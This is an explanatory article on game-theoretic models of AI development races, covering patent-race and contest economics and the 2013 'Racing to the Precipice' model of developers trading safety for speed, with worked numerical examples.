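# Game-theoretic models in which competition erodes AI safety investment

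## What a race model is

A race model is a game in which players gain by finishing first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as those made in price wars, nuclear deterrence or chess. In the AI versions, the players are usually developers, meaning firms or teams racing to build a powerful system first. A frontier developer is one building the most capable AI models. A developer's safety effort is whatever speed or resources it gives up to lower the chance of disaster. In many of these models, including a 2013 one about teams that trade safety for speed, rivals put in less safety effort than they would choose if they could decide together.

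In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety knowledge advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an obstacle to pacing: a firm may expect that slowing down would only let a competitor get ahead. Whether a firm does lose by slowing down depends on how much speed helps, how dangerous speed is and how the rival responds. A race model represents each of these with a number so that the consequences can be calculated.

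### Players, choices, payoffs

A modeller sets up a game by listing the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. For a firm, it is usually profit.

The players' choices range from simple to fine-grained. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each AI company permanently fixes the share of its computing power that goes into making models more capable. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment.

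Since nobody knows who will win or whether anything will go wrong, the payoffs are expected values. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability, so an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of nothing has an expected value of 8. Comparing choices this way assumes that a firm cares only about the average, which is a simplification if one bad outcome would ruin the firm.

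A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who each have a favourite coffee shop but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left would drink alone. When a game has two equilibria, the definition isn't enough to predict which one the players will reach. An equilibrium can also be bad for every player. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them.

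### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms race for a prize worth 10, the extra value of winning. Each firm chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and if they choose differently, the fast firm wins 80% of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a fast winner causes one with probability *q*. A disaster leaves both firms with nothing.

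If both are careful, each has a 0.5 chance of winning 10, so each expects 5. If only one is fast, it wins with probability 0.8 and avoids disaster with probability 1 − *q*, so it expects 8(1 − *q*). Its careful rival expects 0.2 × 10 = 2. If both are fast, each expects 5(1 − *q*).

| Expected payoff | Formula | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, both careful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
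| The fast firm, rival careful | 8(1 − *q*) | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| The careful firm, rival fast | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each firm, both fast | 5(1 − *q*) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

When *q* = 0.3, a firm should go fast whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful, going fast yields 5.6, while being careful yields 5. If the rival goes fast, going fast yields 3.5, while being careful yields 2. The rival faces the same choice, so both go fast and each ends up with 3.5, although each would have had 5 if both had been careful.

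This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. The highest is for betraying a cooperator, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual betrayal, and cooperating with a betrayer. Here they are 5.6, 5, 3.5 and 2. Promises alone do not help, because a firm that completely trusts its rival's promise of care still gets 0.6 more by breaking its own. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing firms for going fast. A penalty of more than 0.6 would make mutual care stable, and one of more than 1.5 would make care the better choice even against a fast rival.

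If the danger rises to *q* = 0.5, each firm does best by matching its rival. Against a careful rival, being careful yields 5 and going fast yields 4; against a fast rival, being careful yields 2 and going fast yields 2.5. Both-careful and both-fast are therefore equilibria, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both firms prefer the careful equilibrium, but a firm that doubts its rival will be careful may go fast instead.

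Whether a firm should be careful depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. At *q* = 0.5, care has an expected value of 2 + 3*p* and speed has one of 2.5 + 1.5*p*, so the firm should be careful if *p* is above 1/3. At *q* = 0.4 the threshold is 5/6, so the firm would need to be more than 83% confident that its rival will be careful. Both settings are assurance games, but a vague public statement might be enough to reassure a firm in the first, while the second would probably require inspections.

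Against a careful rival, a firm does better to choose speed when 8(1 − *q*) > 5, which means *q* < 0.375. Against a fast rival, it does better to choose speed when 5(1 − *q*) > 2, which means *q* < 0.6. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is between 0 and 0.375, and an assurance game when *q* is between 0.375 and 0.6. Above 0.6, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the firms need no agreement. At *q* = 0.7, for instance, a firm facing a fast rival gets 2 if it stays careful and 1.5 if it chooses speed.

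The size of the prize does not affect either cutoff. With a prize of 1,000, the cutoffs are still 0.375 and 0.6, because in this example a disaster destroys only the prize, so a bigger prize raises the gain from speed and the loss from disaster in the same proportion. The cutoffs depend on how much speed helps. If a fast firm beats a careful one with probability *w*, they are 1 − 1/(2*w*) and 2*w* − 1. At *w* = 0.6 they fall to about 0.17 and 0.2, and at *w* = 0.5, where speed gives no advantage, they fall to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and lists the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. In the example, those benefits would lower *w*, because a fast firm would win the prize less often if customers preferred the careful firm's product.

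### The word "race" does not settle which game it is

People who write about AI often treat "race" and "prisoner's dilemma" as the same thing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI safety scenarios as games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. This is harmless for sorting test questions, but a description of AI development shouldn't assume that a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, the same two firms, racing for the same prize under the same rules, play either game depending on *q*.

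The pattern survives in much more elaborate models. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously while a disaster threatens whenever the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety knowledge. When that danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint between level firms is not. At intermediate danger racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high danger only pacing remains. (These results concern strategies that depend on where the firms currently stand, rather than on who did what earlier.)

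Other payoffs produce games that the symmetric example doesn't cover. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead, and find conditions under which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In a game called Deadlock, both players are better off if both race than if both are safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind in each round, where two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 times the probability of avoiding that loss, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13%.

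The argument that nobody can slow down because AI development is a race is incomplete without claims about how dangerous developers think speed is and how much speed helps them.

### Who else pays, and two benchmarks

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone who has no say in it and that the chooser does not consider. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts externalities among the market failures in AI because many potential harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to spend money reducing them. A firm that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

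In the two-firm example at *q* = 0.3, a firm that abandons mutual care gains 0.6 in expected value, while its rival loses 3. The rival's loss comes entirely from its smaller chance of winning. The danger adds nothing to it, since a loser gets nothing with or without a disaster. The danger would also harm the rival if each firm had an existing business worth 5 that a disaster would wipe out. If one firm were fast and the other careful, a disaster would happen with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the careful firm would lose another 1.2 in expected value. This additional loss is a hazard externality, meaning the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

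The existing business also changes the game. If both firms are careful, each now gets 10. A firm that goes fast against a careful rival gets 5.6 + 3.8 = 9.4, so it does better to be careful too. If its rival goes fast, it still does better to go fast, getting 7 rather than 5.8. The prisoner's dilemma at *q* = 0.3 has become an assurance game, because each firm can now lose its existing business as well as the race.

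Researchers use two benchmarks to judge whether racing is too fast. The joint-profit benchmark is the choice that maximises the developers' combined payoff, and the social benchmark is the choice that maximises welfare for everyone, including consumers and bystanders. In the original example, without the existing businesses, two careful firms share 10, a fast and a careful one share 10 − 8*q*, and two fast ones share 10 − 10*q*. The joint-profit benchmark is therefore for both firms to be careful whenever speed carries any danger.

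The social benchmark includes effects on consumers and bystanders, which the example leaves out. Suppose that when both firms go fast and nothing goes wrong, consumers get a useful product sooner and gain an extra 6. At *q* = 0.3, that adds 4.2 in expectation to the firms' combined 7, so the race yields 11.2 for society, compared with 10 from mutual care. Suppose also that a disaster harms bystanders by some amount *D*. The race then yields 11.2 − 0.3*D*, and mutual care is better for society as well as for the firms once *D* exceeds 4. The consumers' gain hardly matters if *D* is enormous, as it would be for the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers. But an agreement to be careful benefits the firms at their customers' expense if *D* is small.

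Most race models judge outcomes only against the joint-profit benchmark, or by the players' own payoffs. Gan compares racing with a common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff, and points out that this is not the social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and losses beyond the companies' own stakes. Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took some of society's losses into account. Leaving out bystanders therefore tends to understate the case for slowing down, while leaving out consumers tends to overstate it, and the two errors need not cancel.

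This gap is the central difficulty for competition law, which normally presumes that rivalry serves consumers and treats an agreement among rivals to slow down as suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court applied that presumption to safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The association's code of ethics banned competitive bidding because, it said, price pressure would produce shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court refused to consider whether that was true. The Sherman Act, the main American statute against restraints of trade, rests on a judgment that competition improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price, and the Court told industries that believe they are exceptions to take the argument to Congress. A race model is an argument that AI development is such an exception, so these models bear on the 2026 dispute over an antitrust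 exemption for AI developers. But a model in which both firms profit by slowing down together would describe a cartel just as well. Telling a safety agreement from a cartel requires the payoffs of consumers and bystanders.

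## Patent races and contests as the source of the models

Most of the mathematics in AI race models comes from two older branches of economics. These are the study of patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first, and the study of contests, in which rivals spend money or effort on a prize that only one can win, such as an election, a lawsuit or a government licence. The economists who built the older models mostly wanted to know how much rivals would spend and whether the spending would benefit anyone, and neither branch was about safety.

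### Paying up front and paying as you go

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race among identical firms that each pay a lump sum for research at the start. A larger payment buys a higher success rate, meaning the chance per year of making the invention if nobody has made it yet. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth *V*, and the others have lost their money. In the notation of Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a firm's expected profit is

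*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *c*(*x*)

where *x* is the firm's own success rate, *X* is the total of all the firms' rates, *c*(*x*) is the lump sum, and *r* is the discount rate, which measures how quickly the prize loses value with delay. The firm's chance of finishing first is *x*/*X*.

A year later Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation* (they reused Loury's title), changed when the firms pay. Their firms may owe a fixed fee at the start, but they pay for research continuously and stop as soon as anyone succeeds. Without the fee, expected profit becomes

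(*xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *X*)

This small change reverses one of Loury's main results, that an extra rival makes each firm do less research. In Lee and Wilde's model, an extra rival makes each firm do more. The table gives results for both models with a prize worth 1, a discount rate of 10% a year and a cost of ½*x*², paid once in Loury's model and every year in Lee and Wilde's.

| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
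|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid up front:** success rate per firm | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Spending per firm | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| Expected months to invention | 12.0 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| **Paid as you go:** success rate per firm | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Expected spending per firm | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Expected months to invention | 8.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

When firms pay up front and at least two are already competing, a new rival makes any given payment less likely to win the prize, so each firm buys less research. A firm that starts out alone may instead buy more when a rival arrives, because a firm more likely to win than all its rivals combined has a lead worth defending. In the example, a lone firm chooses a rate of 0.40, raises it to 0.50 when its first rival arrives, and lowers it only as more rivals enter.

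When firms pay for research as they go, a firm does best to choose the research rate at which marginal cost equals *V* minus its expected profit from the race. That difference is what the firm gains by winning now instead of continuing. With two firms, continuing is worth 0.30, so winning now gains 0.70. A third firm lowers the value of continuing to 0.19 and raises the gain from winning now to 0.81, so each firm speeds up. Each also expects to pay the higher cost for a shorter time.

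Vickers objects to calling the two results opposites, since one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. A firm that pays as it goes can work faster and still spend less over the whole race, because the race ends sooner. This happens in the example, where expected spending per firm falls from 0.162 to 0.047 as the number of firms grows from two to ten. Vickers also combined the two kinds of cost in a model where firms buy laboratories at the start and pay researchers until someone succeeds, but could not determine in general whether an extra rival raises or lowers effort. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they buy data centres upfront and pay for salaries and electricity as they go, so these models give no clear prediction about the effect of a new entrant. Gan finds a similar ambiguity for a different reason: whether an extra AI company makes the others race harder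 depends on whether it adds a danger of its own.

The models do agree that more firms bring the invention sooner, and that for any given number of firms, each does too much research because it ignores the loss it causes its rivals by lowering their chances of winning. If the two firms that pay up front could decide together, each would choose a rate of 0.26 instead of 0.50. The invention would take 23 months instead of 12, and each firm's expected profit would rise from 0.33 to 0.39. In Loury's model, free entry adds a second inefficiency because firms keep joining until no profit is left.

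Loury's welfare calculation treats the prize as the invention's whole value, so its benchmark is the firms' joint profit. If the public gains more from the invention than the winner does, as it would from a good vaccine, the race may not be too fast. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research could push innovation past the socially optimal level. Their market "may entail excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking", where the risk is that a research project fails, not that it causes an accident. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, in *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, reached a similar result for technologies that affect natural resources. In their model, monopoly delayed invention, while competition for patents could bring it too early, depending on the economy's stock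 of the resource. Whether a race was too fast therefore depended on the model's assumptions even before anyone added a danger to the models.

### Head starts, leapfrogging and giving up

In the models above, no firm can be ahead of another. A firm's chance of success depends only on its current rate of research, so a firm that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to the invention than one that has just started. Vickers points out that, strictly speaking, these are not models of races.

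In the simplest example in Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on research, and the race is profitable for one firm but loses money for two that both stay in. The slightest head start is then enough to keep a rival out, which they call ε-preemption (ε denotes a tiny quantity). If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever the other did. The follower would still be facing a loss at that point and would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even though discovery is a matter of luck and it might have won.

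This changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. Leapfrogging is possible when the work is split into stages, because a follower that happens to finish the first stage early jumps ahead, and the former leader may then quit. It is also possible when firms can't immediately see each other's progress. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, firms advance zero, one or two steps per period and see each other's progress only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without rivals would always take one step at a time. Two firms that are level take two steps per period, at least near the finish. A firm two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows down.

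A firm exactly one step behind the leader randomizes between sprinting and quitting. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1, and sprinting, which means taking two steps at once, costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, and a tie gives each an even chance of the prize. If the leader always took one step, the follower would sprint and tie. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and one step would have been enough for the leader to win. In equilibrium the leader sprints 40% of the time and the follower quits 60% of the time. The shorter the delay before firms see each other's progress, the smaller the gap at which a follower gives up.

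Vickers, partly in joint work with Christopher Harris, studied how far ahead a firm must be in a patent race before its rival gives up. Distance from the finish matters, but a firm that values the prize more, is more patient or does research more efficiently can deter a rival that is closer to finishing. A firm can also gain an advantage from wanting only to stop its rival. An incumbent monopolist, for example, may not care about owning a new patent as long as no newcomer gets it, and in the model this makes the newcomer more likely to stay out.

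Vickers also solved a tug-of-war, part of the line of work that Harris and Vickers published in 1987, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. If each firm's effort is 1 when they are level, the leader's effort is still 1 at a gap of one stage, while the follower's is 1/2. The leader's and follower's efforts fall to 1/2 and 1/8 at a gap of two stages, and to 1/8 and 1/64 at three. Over these three gaps, the leader's chance of completing the next stage rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9. In a more realistic version, where the first firm to finish a fixed number of stages wins, firms also compete hardest when they are close, and harder still near the end.

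A laggard in a patent race gives up because research costs money that it is unlikely to recover. If AI laggards also gave up, a developer with a clear lead would have no rival pushing it to cut corners. But in Fudenberg and Koh's AI model, development has no direct cost, and in the equilibrium where the leader holds back, the follower races until it catches up. The same can happen in Roussel and colleagues' game between two states. Whether AI laggards drop out probably depends on how expensive it is to stay in the race and on what a developer can earn without finishing first.

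### Tullock's contest

A contest model represents only the rivalry, without the research process or its timing. The standard version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 analysis of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture a privilege such as a monopoly licence. Each of *n* players chooses an amount *x* to spend, which it does not get back whether it wins or loses. A contest success function converts the players' spending into their chances of winning. Tullock's simplest one gives each player a chance equal to its share of total spending, so a player who spends 3 against a rival's 1 wins three times out of four.

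With a prize worth *V* and total spending *S*, a player's expected profit is *Vx*/*S* − *x*. Spending a little more raises the player's expected winnings at the rate *V*(*S* − *x*)/*S*² and raises its cost at the rate 1. At the best choice these are equal. Identical players spend the same amount in equilibrium, so *S* = *nx*. Substituting that gives

*V*(*n* − 1)*x* / (*n*²*x*²) = 1, and therefore *x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

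Together the players spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, so rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that they use up competing for it, is (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Players | Spending per player, as a share of *V* | Rent dissipation | Expected profit per player, as a share of *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

Each player spends less as the number of players grows, but total spending rises. Loury's race has the same pattern because the two models are related. If each firm's success rate is proportional to its spending and firms don't care about delay (*r* = 0), Loury's profit formula becomes Tullock's.

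Dissipation measures waste only if the spending does nothing except decide who wins. This is roughly true of bribes but much less true of research, which usually produces knowledge that other people can use. A dissipation of 90% in an AI contest would therefore not mean that 90% of the money had been wasted.

The simple formula also fixes how strongly spending affects the result. A common generalisation raises each player's spending to a power *m* before taking shares, so a higher *m* makes the result depend more on spending and less on luck. When two players compete for a prize *V*, each spends *mV*/4 in equilibrium, as long as *m* is no more than 2. Together they spend the full value of the prize at *m* = 2 but only a quarter of it at *m* = 0.5. The number of rivals can therefore matter less than how strongly spending affects the result.

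### Ratios, differences and winner-take-all bidding

In Tullock's formula only the ratio of efforts matters. Spending 2 against 1 gives the same odds as spending 200 against 100. Jack Hirshleifer compared this in 1989 with a difference form, in which only the gap matters, so that 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 101 against 100. The usual difference form is the logit, where a player's chance of winning is

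*e*^(*kx*) divided by the sum of the same expression for every player

and *k* measures how much each unit of advantage counts. With *k* = 1, a player who trails by 1 wins 27% of the time, and one who trails by 3 wins 5% of the time.

Hirshleifer objected that the ratio form rules out peace. If both players spend nothing, either could win the whole prize by spending a penny, so mutual restraint is never an equilibrium, and a modeller who chooses this form has partly assumed that the players will fight. In the difference form, a penny buys almost no advantage. When neither of two players is spending anything, the first spending by one of them raises its expected winnings at the rate *kV*/4 per unit spent. With a prize of 10 and *k* = 0.3, that rate is 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, so both players do best to spend nothing. With *k* = 0.5 it is 1.25, and spending nothing is no longer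 an equilibrium.

Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 which assumptions lead to the ratio form and which lead to the logit. Both require, among other things, that the odds between two contestants don't depend on what a third is doing. The ratio form follows if the chances of winning stay the same when everyone's effort doubles, and the logit follows if they stay the same when everyone's effort rises by the same amount. The logit's assumption seems more natural for AI developers when the advantage is a lead measured in months. Gan uses a logit over arrival dates in a calibrated model of frontier companies.

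In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins for certain and everybody pays their bid. Two bidders who both value the prize at 10 cannot settle on fixed bids, because each would want to bid slightly more than the other until the bids approached 10, and then one of them would do better to bid nothing. In equilibrium each picks a bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 10 equally likely. The average bid is 5, so together they spend an average of 10, the full value of the prize. As in the tug-of-war, rivals spend most when they are evenly matched. If one of them values the prize at only 5, that bidder stays out half the time, and average total spending drops from 10 to 3.75.

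Economists have modeled a race to artificial general intelligence as a looser form of all-pay contest, in which every team pays but the biggest spender can still fail. A team that spends *x* while its rival spends *y* succeeds with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance the team's technology allows and *b* reflects how hard the problem is. Success is worth 1, and each unit of spending costs *c*. The teams care about winning and will spend any amount that lets them break even on average, so a team is willing to spend until their combined spending reaches *a*/*c* − *b*. The team with the higher limit spends up to it, and the other stays out.

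Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 2 for both teams, but spending costs the first team 0.1 per unit and the second 0.16. Their limits are then 6 and 3. The first team spends 6 and has a 60% chance of success, and the second spends nothing. Now suppose the first team cares about profit instead. On its own it would spend only 2, which leaves room for the second team to enter. The first then spends about 1.9 and the second about 1.1. Together they spend half of what the first spent alone, and the chance that either succeeds falls to 48%.

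The model's main policy conclusion is that few teams will ever compete for artificial general intelligence, which would make the race easier to control. That conclusion is fragile because it depends on teams that would rather win than make money, and even then two teams compete only if their limits are exactly equal. In reality, several companies are racing. The model is also of little use for studying safety. A government can discourage teams with a tax on a dangerous winner, but the teams choose only how much to spend, not how careful to be.

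### Adding a danger that others share

In the older models, the harm from a race is that firms spend money on beating rivals and may produce the invention too soon. A firm that loses is poorer but can return to its other business. Fudenberg and Koh, comparing their model with earlier patent races, emphasize that research in theirs creates a shared risk of disaster. In Gan's model, too, a catastrophe at any one company destroys what all of them have at stake.

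Such a danger weakens the incentive to spend in Tullock's contest. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10. Without the danger, each spends 2.5. Now suppose that each unit of spending by either firm adds 2 percentage points to the probability of a disaster, which would destroy the prize and an existing business worth 20 at each firm. If the firms still spent 2.5 each, that probability would be 10%. But each firm wants to protect its business and its chance of the prize, so each cuts its spending to about 1.56, and the probability falls to about 6%.

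Each unit a firm spends also raises the expected damage to its rival's business by 0.4, which is a hazard externality. If the firm took that into account, it would spend 1.25, and the probability of disaster would be 5%. Even then, the firms would be competing for the prize, which is wasteful for them in the way Tullock described.

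## The 2013 model of teams that trade safety for speed

In Tullock's contest, players win by spending money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams win by giving up safety instead. The eight-page report came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and researchers who model AI races often start from it or dispute it. The journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds a caution that the results might not hold in more realistic models.

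### The rules

In the model, *n* teams compete to build advanced AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could do so if it took no precautions. Capabilities are independent random numbers between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the risk. The AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

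A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity would mostly reflect what it loses by coming second.

Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so µ determines how much they matter compared with capability. At µ = 9, the average gap between two teams' capabilities is 3, so taking fewer precautions rarely changes who wins. At µ = 0.3, the average gap is 0.1, and a slightly more reckless team will often beat a more capable one.

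If the teams could decide together, they would all choose total safety. Every score would fall by 1, so the same team would win, and there would be no disaster. Total safety is therefore always the joint-profit benchmark in this model, partly because the model includes no penalty for delay. Precautions can make a team fall behind its rivals, but no team is worse off merely because the AI arrives later.

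### Three equilibria

The teams' choices depend on what they know about capabilities. When they don't know everyone's capabilities, the equilibrium can be found by checking whether a team would gain from lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut makes the team more likely to win. Winning at safety level *s* is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain from winning is *es*. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in every case where the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the expected gain from winning more often equals the expected loss from the added risk.

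**No information.** Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Dividing both sides by ε gives

*es*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*)

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. An extra rival doesn't change the benefit of a cut, but it lowers the cost, because a team that is less likely to win is also less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters.

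**Private information.** Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, *x*. More capable teams end up with higher scores, so a team wins if all *n* − 1 rivals have a capability below *x*, which has probability (*x*/µ)^(*n* − 1). How many rivals a team can overtake by cutting its safety depends on how tightly the scores are bunched. If safety rises with capability at the rate *s*′, scores rise only at the rate 1 − *s*′, and a cut of ε is enough to pass rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *s*′) higher. The condition is now

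*es*(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2) / ((1 − *s*′)µ^(*n* − 1)) = (*x*/µ)^(*n* − 1)

The left side is the gain from winning times the added chance of winning, and the right side is the chance that the team would have won anyway. This simplifies to *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), and the solution is

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. The weak team risks more because it seldom wins, so the danger it adds seldom becomes real.

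**Public information.** If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. Here the condition compares two payoffs instead of a tiny change. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the runner-up would have to go below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader takes as much care as it can without inviting a challenge, so it chooses

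*s* = Δ/*e*

or total safety if its margin is at least *e*. With *e* = 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up could win by going just below 0.2, but it would then get no more than 0.2, which is also what it gets by losing.

If the top two teams are exactly tied, the leader has no margin and takes no safety precautions. At any shared safety level above zero, either team could be certain of winning by going slightly lower, just as two shops selling the same product undercut each other's prices. The undercutting stops only at zero safety, where disaster is certain and both teams get nothing.

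The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* for the winner, over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Disaster risk when µ is low | Disaster risk when µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Own capability | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), if µ < *k* | *k*^*n* / ((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |
| Every capability | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |

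Here *k* is *en* − *e* + 1, the capability at which a team with private information becomes totally safe. The next table gives numerical values for these formulas.

| Enmity and µ | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
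| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate *e* or µ for real AI developers. The zeros also depend on the assumption that a sufficiently careful team can eliminate all danger.

### Capability, enmity and the number of teams

A higher µ lowers the risk in all three cases because teams gain less from skimping on safety. As µ approaches zero, teams take no precautions at all. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

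Lower enmity also makes the race safer. With two teams, public information and µ = 2, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. The report's suggestions for reducing enmity include building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. A losing firm then gets something it values from the winner's success, which has the same effect on behaviour as lower enmity. Suppose *e* is 1, the firms pledge half the prize, and each regards donating the prize to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. The pledge then lowers effective enmity to 0.625 and cuts the 42% risk to 28%. However, the firms must be able to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the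 courts.

Adding teams raises the danger under public information. It also raises the danger when teams have no information, unless µ is so high that they are all totally safe. With private information, more teams can make the race safer. For example, at *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to have low capability. This explanation is incomplete, because adding teams also changes which of them take risks. A team is totally safe if its capability is above 1.5 when there are two teams, or above 3 when there are five. The winner falls short of total safety more often with five teams (24% of races) than with two (14%). But it falls short by less, because the best of five teams is usually close to the threshold even when it misses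 it. In those races, its average chance of causing a disaster is 1/6, compared with 1/3 for the best of two.

The benefit doesn't last as more teams join. In the same example, the risk is about 3% with three or four teams, 4.0% with five and 6.4% with six. The benefit also requires a high µ, since five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8. Under public information, going from two teams to five at µ = 4 raises the risk from 12% to 27%. The reversal is therefore a weak argument for having more competitors, especially if they can see how far along the others are.

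### The curse of too much information

The report's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Such knowledge is an example of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a danger that comes from true information.

A team that learns its capability is low has little to lose by taking more risk, while one that learns its capability is high uses some of its advantage to be more careful. That caution brings the stronger team's score closer to those of the teams behind it, so each trailing team can overtake more rivals with a given cut in safety.

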